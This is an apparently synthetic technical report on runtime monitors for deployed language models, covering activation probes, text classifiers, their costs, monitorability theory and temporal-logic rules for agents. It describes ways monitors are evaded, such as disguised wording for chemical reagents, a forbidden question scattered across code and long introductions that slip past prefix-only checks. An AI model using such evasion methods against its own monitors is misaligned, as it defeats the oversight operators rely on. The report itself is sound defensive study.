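# Designing low-overhead runtime monitors for deployed language models

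## What a runtime monitor is and what it can observe

A runtime monitor observes a program while it runs and issues verdicts about its behaviour. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, the monitor works on real requests, and its verdict can stop or redirect an answer before it does any harm. Developers use such monitors mainly to guard against misuse, such as requests for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network.

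Developers also train their models to refuse requests like these, but so far users have kept finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round that training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks about chemical weapons on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after excluding any that failed against a model with no refusal training. Claude's own training blocked 14% of them, and adding monitors on the prompt and the response raised this to 95%.

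### How a model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a 400-token response takes roughly 400 forward passes.

A language model generates a response in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, usually in a single pass, and stores intermediate results in a cache so that later passes don't have to repeat the work. Prefill ends with the first token of the response, and decoding then produces the rest, one token per pass. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM*, a walkthrough of a widely used serving engine, that arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory speed limits decoding. The graphics processor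 (GPU) has to load all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, to compute each new token during decoding.

A monitor can read the whole prompt before the response begins, but the response arrives piece by piece. To stop a response while it is being generated, the monitor has to evaluate unfinished text.

During each pass, the model also computes internal values called activations, which users never see. Every token goes through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, typically thousands long. The model uses these numbers to compute the next token, and the software normally discards most of them. No programmer assigned them meanings, but they depend on everything in the conversation up to that point, and a small classifier called a probe can learn which patterns among them tend to accompany harmful content.

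Loading all the weights to produce a single token for a single user would be very wasteful, so a serving engine handles many users' requests together in a batch. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) explains that the saving comes from the GPU reading the weights once per step for the whole batch. Modern engines use continuous batching. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* says that the scheduler removes finished requests at every generation step and replaces them with waiting ones, so a short request doesn't have to sit until the longest one ends.

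Batching makes activations harder to monitor. The activations for dozens of unrelated conversations sit side by side, in an arrangement that can change from one step to the next, and the monitor has to match each row to the right conversation. Batching also makes it hard to pause one conversation without delaying others. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes inside live serving engines, can make the engine wait for a probe's result, but in vLLM that wait stalls every request in the batch, including those from users who are not under suspicion.

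### Three places to watch

A monitor can watch the prompt, the activations or the text of the response.

A monitor can check the prompt before the model responds, so catching a harmful one can prevent the response altogether. The prompt reveals the user's request, but requests are often ambiguous. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because attackers' prompts look very much like those from people defending networks, and defenders send many such prompts. A user can also hide the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user scatters the words of a forbidden question across functions in a piece of code, then asks the model to put them together and answer. Even an openly harmful prompt may do no damage, since the model may refuse.

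The response text is the closest thing to the harm itself, because it is what the user would receive. When the model runs commands as an agent, its output also includes the tool calls that would carry out an attack. A monitor that watches the output can ignore a harmful question that got a harmless reply, but it can miss harmful content that is disguised. Attackers have told models to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, or posed a riddle in which "winter's breath" stood for hydrochloric acid. To a classifier that sees only the response, the result looks like a recipe or whimsical writing. The disguise is much easier to spot with the prompt included, which is why Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers, text classifiers that judge a response together with the prompt that produced it.

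A model produces activations for both prompt and response tokens, so a probe can cover both. Activations reveal what the model has computed from the conversation so far, which neither text states explicitly. Some of this information concerns harm, and a simple classifier can extract it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that small probes on a frozen model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached an F1 score of 99% on one safety benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.) The drop of about fifteen points between benchmarks suggests that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the material it is tested on.

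A probe works if certain numerical patterns inside the model reliably accompany harmful exchanges, whatever those patterns represent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares these internal signals to gut intuitions, which is a helpful image but assumes more than a probe needs.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on Beam, a model from Reflection AI. In one simulated session, a user presents the destruction of a company's billing records as the routine closing of an account. The probe raised no alarm at the harmless opening request, but it flagged the order to overwrite the database, then the model's reasoning and the command that followed. A general-purpose language model used as a text classifier flagged nothing, though it was given the same passages and the preceding context.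 The researchers chose this session to illustrate their method, so it doesn't establish which kind of monitor is better. In their tests on short, isolated requests, text classifiers did better when false alarms had to be rare.

Reading activations also has practical drawbacks. Only whoever runs the model can do it; a company that rents a model through someone else's service usually gets only text. A probe also works only with the model it was built for, because the same activation values mean something different in another model. A text classifier can be used with different models, and a person can check its verdict by reading the same text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends using internal signals and independent text filters together, because disguised wording often defeats text filters, while activations are in many cases harder to manipulate.

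### False alarms, misses and overhead

A runtime monitor is like the bag check at a football stadium. Fifty thousand people each bring a bag, and 20 of the bags contain a knife. The guards find 15 of the knives, so their recall, the share of harmful cases flagged, is 75%. The other five knives are misses. The guards also stop 500 people whose bags are harmless. These are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases flagged, is about 1%. The overhead is the guards' wages and the time everyone spends queuing.

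Of the 515 people who end up at the side table, 500 did nothing wrong. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, nearly everyone the guards stop is innocent, because nearly everyone in the crowd is innocent. Language-model traffic is similar, with harmful requests making up a tiny part of it. The guards could open more bags and would probably find more knives, but they would also annoy more supporters and make the queue longer.

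A false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response. A monitor that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm in a single response, so a 1% rate per token can flag far more than 1% of harmless responses. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's thresholds by the share of entire harmless sessions it flagged, since one false alarm can be enough to interrupt someone's work.

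Overhead likewise comes in two forms, extra computation and extra waiting. Kramár and colleagues note that a second language model that reads everything could double the cost of a service if it is about as capable as the model it watches. A probe adds far less computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations, but it still adds some overhead. With 64 people using Beam at once on four GPUs, Alfano and colleagues found that adding their probe to those same GPUs cut the number of tokens produced per second by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to its own GPU reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, the figure given in the paper's abstract, but this required a fifth GPU.

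### What the first production-scale system cost

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, show the trade-offs between these quantities. The system used two text classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses. The response classifier produced a score at every token, so the software could cut off a response partway through. An early prototype held up well against more than 3,000 hours of attacks by invited testers, but it was impractical to deploy because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service.

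The revised version was much closer to usable. Sharma and colleagues reported a computing overhead of 23.7% and a rise in refusals on production traffic of 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure represents about nineteen extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and another sample could easily have given a somewhat different result. The overhead was estimated from typical costs per token, not measured directly.

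Even so, 23.7% more compute means nearly one additional machine for every four already running, and the operator pays for it on all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. A 0.38-point rise in the refusal rate means 3,800 more refusals per million conversations. Anthropic's researchers wrote a year later that the added compute and refusals had limited the system's viability in deployment.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a successor to the 2025 monitors would add roughly 1% to the compute used to serve Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. These figures aren't perfectly comparable with those from 2025, because the older refusal figure is an increase over an unguarded model, while the newer one is the monitor's own flag rate. The guarded models also differ, and the same monitor adds a smaller percentage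 to the compute of a larger model. Still, these differences are too small to explain the fall in added compute from about 24% to about 1%. Most of the reduction came from using a cascade, in which a probe screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a text classifier.

### Runtime verification

Monitors are studied in runtime verification, the branch of computer science concerned with checking programs as they run, which has had that name since about 2001. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict." A trace is the sequence of events observed so far, such as a language model's tokens, messages or tool calls. The monitor checks the trace against a property, which is a rule about behaviour. Formally, a property is the set of all traces that obey the rule.

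An agent might be required never to delete a file it hasn't backed up. Its developers can gain confidence that it complies in three ways. They can test it before release by giving it a few hundred tasks and looking for violations, but this covers only those tasks. They can try to prove that it complies in every possible run. Or they can attach a monitor that follows each real run and raises an alarm if the agent deletes a file it hasn't backed up.

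In symbols, write *φ* for the rule, ⟦*φ*⟧ for the set of traces that obey it, and *L*(*S*) for the set of all traces the system *S* could ever produce. A proof has to establish

*L*(*S*) ⊆ ⟦*φ*⟧,

that every possible trace obeys the rule. A monitor has one trace *w* in front of it and only has to work out whether

*w* ∈ ⟦*φ*⟧.

The monitoring problem is usually much easier, and solving it doesn't require a description of how the system works inside. Leucker and Schallhart remark that building a monitor into the finished software amounts to "testing forever."

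Runtime monitoring suits language models fairly well. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that proving them correct before deployment is impractical because their internal reasoning is opaque, their outputs vary from run to run and their developers keep updating them. Testing before release is still worthwhile, but attackers keep inventing prompts that the tests didn't include.

Monitoring answers an easier question but gives a weaker result, because it covers only the runs observed, and only up to the latest event. If the agent has deleted nothing yet, it has not broken the rule, but its next command could. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) therefore gives monitors a third possible output besides true and false, for cases where the events so far don't settle whether the rule holds. A monitor can also correctly report a violation without preventing it, as when it receives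 the record of a deletion after the file is gone.

Some properties we want to monitor in language models have never been defined exactly, a difficulty that mostly didn't arise in the older theory. The rule "no deletion without a backup" can be written down exactly, provided the log records every backup and deletion, but nobody has written down the exact set of texts that would help a person build a weapon. Probes and text classifiers learn an approximation of that set from labelled examples and output a score. Leucker and Schallhart's definition covers such monitors because it allows a verdict to be a probability. A designer can prove that a monitor for an exact rule is sound, meaning that its verdicts are never wrong. For a classifier, the designer can only measure how often it errs on a sample, and that error rate may not hold if future traffic differs from the sample.

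## Deciding which rules a monitor can check

Some rules can't be monitored even though they are stated exactly. Suppose a customer-service agent runs continuously under two rules: it must never reveal the administrator password, and every customer message must eventually get a reply. A monitor can detect every breach of the password rule as it happens, but it can never determine whether the reply rule has been broken or satisfied. It can't report a violation because a customer who has waited three weeks might still get a reply tomorrow, and it can't declare the rule satisfied because the next message might go unanswered.

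A property is monitorable if some monitor can check it with a stated guarantee. Bollig traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks. Later researchers required different guarantees, so the same property could be monitorable in one paper and not in another. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) puts these definitions on a single scale, with fewer properties qualifying as the guarantee gets stronger.

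### Properties and verdicts

Aceto and colleagues allow a trace to be finite, if the run stops, or infinite, if it never does. No real run is infinite, but it is convenient to treat an agent with no scheduled end as if it might never stop. As before, a property *P* is a set of traces.

A monitor reads the trace event by event and can accept it, reject it or keep waiting. It must base each verdict on the events so far, called a finite prefix, and the verdict is irrevocable. Rejecting a prefix therefore rejects every possible continuation of it.

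This makes a verdict a very strong claim. Write *s* for the prefix and *sf* for the whole trace if *f* comes next. Rejecting at *s* is correct only if

*sf* ∉ *P* for every continuation *f*,

and accepting at *s* is correct only if *sf* ∈ *P* for every *f*. The empty continuation counts too, since the run may stop where it is. Once an agent has printed the password, nothing it prints afterwards can undo the leak, so the monitor can reject. Until then it can only wait, because the password could always come next.

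Some monitoring tools also give provisional verdicts, such as "no violation so far", and withdraw them if later events require it. Such a tool can report something about any property, but it may never reach a final verdict. Acting on a provisional alarm can also deprive the user of an answer, because the software may cut off a response that would have turned out fine.

### Soundness and completeness

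A monitor is sound for *P* if every trace it accepts is in *P* and every trace it rejects is outside *P*. It is satisfaction-complete if it accepts every trace in *P*, violation-complete if it rejects every trace outside *P*, and complete if it does both. At the stadium, if guards never stopped an innocent supporter, their alarms would be sound, and if they found every knife, they would be violation-complete.

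Some fields use "sound" in nearly the opposite way. In work on finding bugs without running the program, a sound tool is one that misses nothing. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) defines a sound analysis as one with no false negatives and a complete analysis as one with no false positives, and *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013) does the same for debuggers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) extends this usage to language models, calling a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, which is violation-completeness in this report's terms.

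Both conventions come from the idea that a sound tool's main conclusion is never false. For a bug-finder, that conclusion is that a program has no bugs, so a sound one must not miss any. For a runtime monitor, it is that something has gone wrong, so a sound one must not raise false alarms. A vendor who advertises a "sound" guardrail could mean either that it catches every violation or that it never raises a false alarm.

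### Why no useful monitor is both

Aceto and colleagues prove that a monitor can be both sound and complete only for trivial properties, which either every trace obeys or no trace obeys. Suppose a monitor *m* is sound and complete for a property *P*, and consider the empty trace *ε*, a run that stops before its first event.

- If *ε* ∈ *P*, completeness requires *m* to accept *ε*. Verdicts are irrevocable, so *m* also accepts every continuation of *ε*, and every trace is a continuation of *ε*. Since *m* is sound, every trace is in *P*.
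- If *ε* ∉ *P*, then *m* has to reject *ε*, and by the same reasoning no trace is in *P*.

An empty response reveals nothing, so for the password rule, a complete monitor would have to approve it before the agent writes anything. The monitor could not then reject the response if the password appeared.

The proof assumes that a run may stop at any moment. If every run went on forever, the monitor would not have to give a verdict on the empty trace, and the negative result would not apply to a few useful properties, such as "the agent's first action is to log in", which a single event settles. *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, identifies these properties. Language-model responses do stop, sometimes after a few tokens, so the negative result applies to them and designers have to accept weaker guarantees.

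### The monitorability hierarchy

Aceto and colleagues arrange those weaker guarantees in a hierarchy. Every level requires soundness and adds a guarantee about when the monitor will reach a verdict.

| Level | Promise added to soundness | A rule that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | Every customer message eventually gets a reply |
| Informative | At least one possible run leads to a verdict | The user approves before the agent buys anything, or the agent keeps sending spending reports for ever |
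| Persistently informative | Whatever has happened so far, a verdict is still possible | The agent never deletes a file, and it eventually reports that it has finished |
| Partially complete | Every violation leads to a verdict, or every satisfaction does | The agent never reveals the password |
| Complete | Every run leads to a verdict | Only trivial rules |

Every property has a sound monitor, because a monitor that never issues a verdict is never wrong. The reply rule has no other kind of sound monitor. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) discusses a rule of the same form, that every request is eventually acknowledged, and concludes that no monitor will ever be useful for it. Adding a deadline solves the problem. If the rule is that every message gets a reply within an hour, the monitor can report a violation as soon as an hour passes without one. *On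 the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) extends the definitions of soundness and completeness to traces with times attached, which rules with deadlines require.

The purchasing rule is informative because approval before the first purchase settles it permanently. But if the agent buys something without approval, the rule depends on whether the agent keeps sending reports for ever, which no finite number of reports can settle. After that purchase, the monitor keeps using computing time but can never reach a verdict. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, describe how to build monitors that detect this and switch themselves off.

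With the file rule, it is always possible for the monitor to reach a verdict, since a deletion at any moment would prove a violation. But the monitor still misses some violations. An agent that deletes nothing but never reports back has broken the rule, and no prefix proves it, because the report might be the next event. The monitor can also never confirm that the agent has complied, because a deletion could still follow the report.

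Partial completeness matters most for stopping harm, and it has two forms, one for safety properties and one for co-safety properties. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that already rules out compliance. Informally, something bad must never happen, and if it does, a monitor can identify when. The password rule and the rule against deleting a file without a backup are both safety properties. A property is a co-safety property if every trace that obeys it has a finite prefix that already guarantees compliance. "The response eventually cites a source" is an example, because nothing later in the response can remove the citation.

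Aceto and colleagues prove that the safety properties are exactly those with a sound and violation-complete monitor. If every violation has a decisive prefix, one after which no continuation can comply, a monitor can reject at that prefix. Conversely, a violation-complete monitor must reject each violating trace at some finite point, and soundness means that no continuation from that point could comply. The same argument shows that co-safety properties are those with a sound and satisfaction-complete monitor.

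Many rules mix the two kinds, as the file rule does. Ciccone and colleagues show that every property has a best safety approximation, the strictest safety property that all compliant runs obey. They also show that monitoring this approximation catches every violation that monitoring the original could catch. For the file rule, the approximation is "the agent never deletes a file", so a developer who only wants to catch violations can monitor that part alone. For the reply rule, the best approximation is a rule that every run obeys, so monitoring it would never detect a violation.

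A person can classify a rule by hand by imagining a run that breaks it and looking for an event after which the run could no longer satisfy the rule, whatever happened next. If every violation has such an event, the rule is a safety property. Software can also classify rules, though Bollig notes that the general problem is PSPACE-complete for rules in a standard automaton format, so no known method is fast on all large rules. Most rules for an agent should be short enough that this doesn't matter.

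### What changes when a response ends

A monitor for the rule "eventually cites a source" can report success as soon as a citation appears. It can't report failure while the model is still generating, because the citation might be in the next sentence. But a language model marks the end of its response with a special token, so the monitor can report failure if that token arrives before any citation.

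The special token changes the theory considerably because it shows the monitor where a response ends. Aceto and colleagues point out that every property becomes monitorable when all traces are finite and the monitor can see their ends. The impossibility proof no longer works, because the monitor can tell an empty prefix from a finished empty response and can wait until the end to give its verdict. On this view the hierarchy collapses, and the monitor can reach a verdict on any exact rule about a single response.

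The monitor may not reach a verdict until the last token, when a user reading along has already seen everything else. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor that checks responses sentence by sentence, similarly notes that a text classifier has the most context when it judges the whole response, but then it can't stop the response midway. Even a violation that occurs at a clear point can reach the user if the software performs its steps in the wrong order. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) observes that a monitor can correctly identify a forbidden phrase and still fail if it releases the piece of text that completed the phrase.

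So the hierarchy still matters for streaming, because it separates the rules a monitor can use to interrupt a response from those it can settle only at the end. A late verdict is fine for an audit log, or if the operator holds back the whole response until the monitor has finished. Otherwise, the operator needs to rewrite the rule. For example, "cites a source within the first 200 tokens" is a safety property that the monitor can settle by token 200, although it would also flag some good answers that put their sources at the bottom.

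### When the event is a classifier's opinion

Everything so far assumes that the monitor can read the relevant events, such as a tool call that deletes a file, directly from the trace. Even then, the monitor's soundness depends on the log being complete and accurate. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies monitors whose traces have lost, reordered or corrupted events. If the record of a backup is missing, a monitor for the backup rule will report a violation that never happened. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested formal rules on recorded attacks against agents and concluded that the rules' value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

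"Harmful" is harder to check because the label comes from a fallible probe or text classifier. A developer can write "no token is ever harmful" as a safety property and build a monitor that is sound with respect to the labels, but any errors in the labels carry over to the monitor's verdict.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, show how much of the formal guarantee can survive this. In one of their examples, an agent is about to send text based on two earlier messages to an outside service, and the rule forbids this if either message concerns a protected company. A classifier puts the probability at 45% for one message and 25% for the other. A monitor that applies a 50% threshold to each message separately lets the call through. But the question is whether at least one message concerns the company, and that is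 more likely. If the two are independent, the probability is

1 − (0.55 × 0.75) ≈ 59%.

But the two messages may not be independent. If the second could concern the company only when the first did, the risk would be 45%. If the two could never both concern it, the risk would be 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor calculates an upper bound that holds however the classifier's judgements are related, and blocks the call if that bound exceeds the permitted risk. With a limit of 50%, it would block this call.

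Soundness in this system means that the monitor never understates the risk, provided the classifier's probabilities are right. This guarantee is much weaker than never being wrong. It also depends on the assumption that attackers can't affect how often the classifier fails. The researchers justify this assumption for classifiers that read only trusted inputs or that resist manipulation, but it may not hold for a monitor against jailbreaks, because jailbreaks are attempts to make classifiers fail.

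### Prefixes that change their meaning

A response can also become harmful late, for example by opening with ordinary chemistry and giving a synthesis route on its second page. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied about 29,000 labelled exchanges and found that only 46% of the sentences in harmful responses to harmful prompts were labelled harmful. The harmful words were spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. For a monitor, a harmless half-page is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the response.

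Text can also become more acceptable as it goes on. Suppose a bank asks for training material on fraud, and the model writes a convincing scam email before explaining how to recognise it. Halfway through, the response contains only the scam email. The monitor should reject it at that point only if the developer's rule calls for it. If the rule forbids any text that a scammer could copy and use, the violation has already happened and the explanation can't undo it, so the rule is a safety property. If the rule forbids responses that help scammers when taken as a whole, the monitor can't reach a reliable verdict until the response ends.

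Li and colleagues in effect chose the safety version. They trained their monitor on the assumption that harmful tokens occur only in harmful responses, so one correctly identified harmful token is enough to show that a response is harmful. Developers who want to interrupt responses have good reason to do the same, and to write their policies about content that does damage once a user has it. The drawback is that the bank will sometimes not get its training material.

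Many streaming monitors try to act before any harmful content appears. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a monitor to forecast how harmful a prefix's likely continuations are. Such a forecast can be useful even if it is wrong about a particular response, whereas a formal verdict has to hold for every continuation, including unlikely ones.

A monitor may react to a topic rather than to harm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared streaming monitors on 300 responses in which people had marked the first unsafe token. Two of the monitors, including a version of Li and colleagues' monitor, tended to fire well before that token, and the researchers suspected that keywords were triggering them. Stopping these responses early did no damage because they later became unsafe. But a monitor that fires on an opening paragraph will probably also stop harmless responses that open the same way.

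Some runtime verification methods give a forecast instead of a certain verdict. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes monitors that always give a yes or no with a level of confidence, even for rules like the reply rule. They assume that the system moves at random among a limited number of states, and they estimate how likely each move is by observing the system. That may suit a machine that repeats the same cycle thousands of times a day, but a conversation almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the monitor would have little data for its estimates.

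### Is the theory any use for language models?

The theory of which rules a monitor can check is arguably of little use for language models. Responses are finite, so a monitor eventually reaches a verdict on every exact rule. The rules that developers care about most are not exact, and for those the guarantees depend on a classifier, which the theory does not cover. Proving that such a rule is a safety property, for example, does not improve the classifier's recall.

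This is largely right about harmful prose, but the theory still helps distinguish an impossible requirement from a monitor that is merely inaccurate. Suppose an engineer wants to save money by checking only the first 100 tokens of each response and declaring the rest safe. No prefix can establish that a response satisfies a safety property while the model is still free to write something harmful next. A better classifier won't help, and an attacker who learns about the shortcut can evade the monitor by asking for a long introduction. More training data may well improve a monitor that reads whole responses but misses a fifth of the harmful ones.

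Some rules are also impossible for any algorithm to check perfectly. Take the rule that a model must never output a program that deletes files. Given any program, a programmer can write a second one that simulates the first without deleting any files, then deletes one if the simulation finishes. A perfect guard would have to determine whether the simulation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Amer and colleagues prove more generally that, if a model can output any string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden.

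Despite this result, a perfect guard exists in principle for real responses, because they have a maximum length. The set of forbidden outputs is therefore finite, and an enormous lookup table could list them all, though no general method could produce the table. The theorem also doesn't show that errors have to be common. In principle, a guard could pass only a finite list of permitted outputs that covers nearly all ordinary traffic. It would never let a forbidden output through and would rarely block an ordinary response.

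Some rules may also be impossible to check efficiently. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can tell certain adversarial prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that filters with no access to the model's internals can't be enough for safety. This gives some reason to build probes, though it doesn't show that any particular probe will catch what a filter misses.

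Amer and colleagues conclude that a requirement that a system "never" output something defined by its meaning or effect should instead state a tolerated error rate and the kinds of traffic and attacker it assumes. If a rule must hold without exception, the developer should look for an action to monitor instead of a text. For example, no guard can tell in every case from a program's code alone whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that sees each command before it runs, and can stop it, only has to recognise the delete command.

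## Writing exact rules over a conversation or agent run

Suppose a company promises that once a customer withdraws consent, its AI agent will never again send that customer's data to an outside party. The rule is exact about order, since the agent may send data before the withdrawal but not after it. Recognising a withdrawal is less exact, because one customer may click a button marked "withdraw consent" while another writes, "I'd rather you kept my details to yourselves from now on."

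A designer can separate the labelling function, which turns each message or tool call into a set of true-or-false facts, from the temporal rule, which checks the order in which those facts occur. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, build monitors this way for models they can observe only through their inputs and outputs. Their labelling function can be ordinary code, a trained classifier or another language model. It can also use the whole history so far, since a message like "yes, do that" is unclear without the one before it.

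The consent rule needs two facts, *withdraw* and *send*. Code can usually detect *send* from the name and arguments of a tool call, while *withdraw* may need a classifier. If a more reliable record exists, such as the company's consent database, the label should come from it. Similarly, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) argues that a model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence that anyone did.

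### The operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from a 1977 paper by Pnueli, adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". A rule about agents rarely needs more than these:

| Operator | True at a given step if |
|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds now and at every later step |
| eventually *p* | *p* holds now or at some later step |
| next *p* | *p* holds at the following step |
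| *p* until *q* | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before that |
| once *p* | *p* holds now or held at some earlier step |

In this notation, with an arrow for "if … then", the consent rule is

always (*withdraw* → always not *send*).

The formula is stricter than the company may want, because a customer who changes their mind can never give consent again. Replacing the second half with "not *send* weak-until *consent*" fixes this. The "weak until" operator allows the wait for consent to last forever. Ordinary "until" requires consent to happen eventually, so an agent that sent nothing would break the rule if the customer never came back.

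Definitions also vary slightly between papers. *ShieldAgent* (2025) requires *p* to hold at the step where *q* arrives as well as before it, so its version forbids a step that both records the new consent and sends the data. Developers should try a formula on a few short traces before trusting it.

### Rewriting the rule event by event

Alamdari and colleagues check rules by formula progression. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule into a new formula stating what the rest of the run must satisfy. Write prg(*φ*) for the result of progressing *φ* through the current event. A fact becomes True if the event has that label and False otherwise. "And", "or" and "not" stay in place while the monitor progresses the parts they join. The temporal operators split into a part about now and a part about later:

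- prg(always *φ*) = prg(*φ*) and always *φ*
- prg(eventually *φ*) = prg(*φ*) or eventually *φ*
- prg(next *φ*) = *φ*
- prg(*φ* until *ψ*) = prg(*ψ*) or (prg(*φ*) and (*φ* until *ψ*))

If the formula shrinks to False, the agent has violated the rule, and if it shrinks to True, the agent has satisfied it. Otherwise the monitor reports that the rule is undecided so far. Here is the consent rule, *R*, over four events:

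| Event | Label | What remains of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the customer's address to a courier | *send* | always (*withdraw* → always not *send*) |
| The customer asks the company to stop sharing their details | *withdraw* | always not *send* |
| The agent looks up a delivery date | none | always not *send* |
| The agent uploads the address to a marketing service | *send* | False |

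The first event changes nothing, because without a withdrawal the "if" part is false and the implication holds. At the second event, *withdraw* is true, so the implication requires "always not *send*". The agent is sending nothing at that moment, so the present part of this requirement is True and "always not *send*" remains for later. The first progression rule also carries *R* forward, giving

(always not *send*) and *R*.

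The monitor can drop *R*, since an agent that never sends data again can't send any after another withdrawal. The third event doesn't change the formula. At the fourth, "not *send*" is False, which makes the whole formula False.

If the monitor sees the upload before it runs, the software can block it. But the formula is now permanently False, so a monitor that blocks on every violation will block everything the agent tries afterwards, including harmless lookups. Alamdari and colleagues have a variant that restores the original rule after each violation. That would be a mistake here because the restored rule doesn't record the withdrawal, so the next upload would go through. Ferrando warns about this kind of reset and distinguishes attempted actions from completed ones. For the consent rule, the monitor can test the proposed upload and, if it blocks the upload, return to the formula it held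 just before, "always not *send*".

The same rule can also be written in terms of past events: whenever the agent sends data, the customer must not have withdrawn consent earlier. A monitor can check this by storing one bit that records whether a withdrawal has occurred. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a system that applies such past-time rules to conversations. *LEANGUARD* (2026) gives a proof, in the proof checker Lean, that its evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies the rule. The proof covers every formula and every history, but not whether the labels are correct.

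### Progression or an automaton

An automaton is a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each possible event. The consent rule needs three states: consent stands, consent withdrawn, and violated. Each event is described by two true-or-false facts, which can combine in four ways, so the table has twelve entries. Checking an event takes one lookup.

Compiling a rule into an automaton amounts to doing the progression in advance. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) make this connection explicit in *MENTOR* with software that translates a company's written procedures, such as those for booking travel, into a finite graph whose nodes hold the formulas still to be satisfied.

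The automaton is faster while the agent is running, and it needs very little memory for each conversation, because all conversations share the table and each one stores only its current state. But the table can become very large, since in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. Merging rules can also add many states. Ten rules with three states each need 30 states if the developer keeps them separate, but up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, as a single automaton. Progression builds only the formulas that a run reaches, though these can pile up if the software doesn't simplify them. For example, a customer who withdraws consent five times would leave five copies of the same ban.

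Practical rules seem to be small. *Agentproof* (2026) uses automata with as few as two states per rule. All 15 agent policies in its evaluation were safety properties, which means a monitor can catch every violation.

Alamdari and colleagues chose progression mainly because it makes rules easier to change and explain. A developer can add a rule without compiling anything, though this is a fairly modest advantage over using a separate small automaton for each rule, where only the new one needs compiling. It is more useful that the remaining formula shows what the agent still has to do or avoid, because software can translate "always not *send*" into English and put it in the agent's prompt.

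Progression can also miss a violation that has become unavoidable. Suppose another rule requires the agent to eventually send the customer's data to an auditor. Once the customer withdraws consent, no continuation can satisfy both rules. A progression monitor may keep both "always not *send*" and "eventually *send*" and still report the outcome as undecided. A compiler can find such conflicts by checking which states still have a compliant continuation. Anand and colleagues' software marks a tool call as unsafe if it would make a later violation unavoidable. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that these cases seldom occur in real specifications, but they may be more common where different departments write the rules.

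For most agents, neither method will add much delay. Ferrando timed a monitoring framework when an agent calls a tool. One monitor raised the time per call from about 0.30 to 0.57 milliseconds, and eight raised it to 1.17 milliseconds. These monitors returned an answer immediately, so the figures exclude the time spent evaluating a rule. But a language model used for labelling will nearly always take far longer.

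### Names, dates and rates

A plain LTL fact doesn't identify which customer it applies to. If *withdraw* is one fact shared by all customers, one customer's withdrawal stops the agent from sending any customer's data. The monitor needs a separate copy of the rule for each customer, or a logic that can express "for every customer *c*". In Ferrando's test with approvals for incident reports, a monitor that did not track which incident each event belonged to let an approval for incident A authorise a report on incident B.

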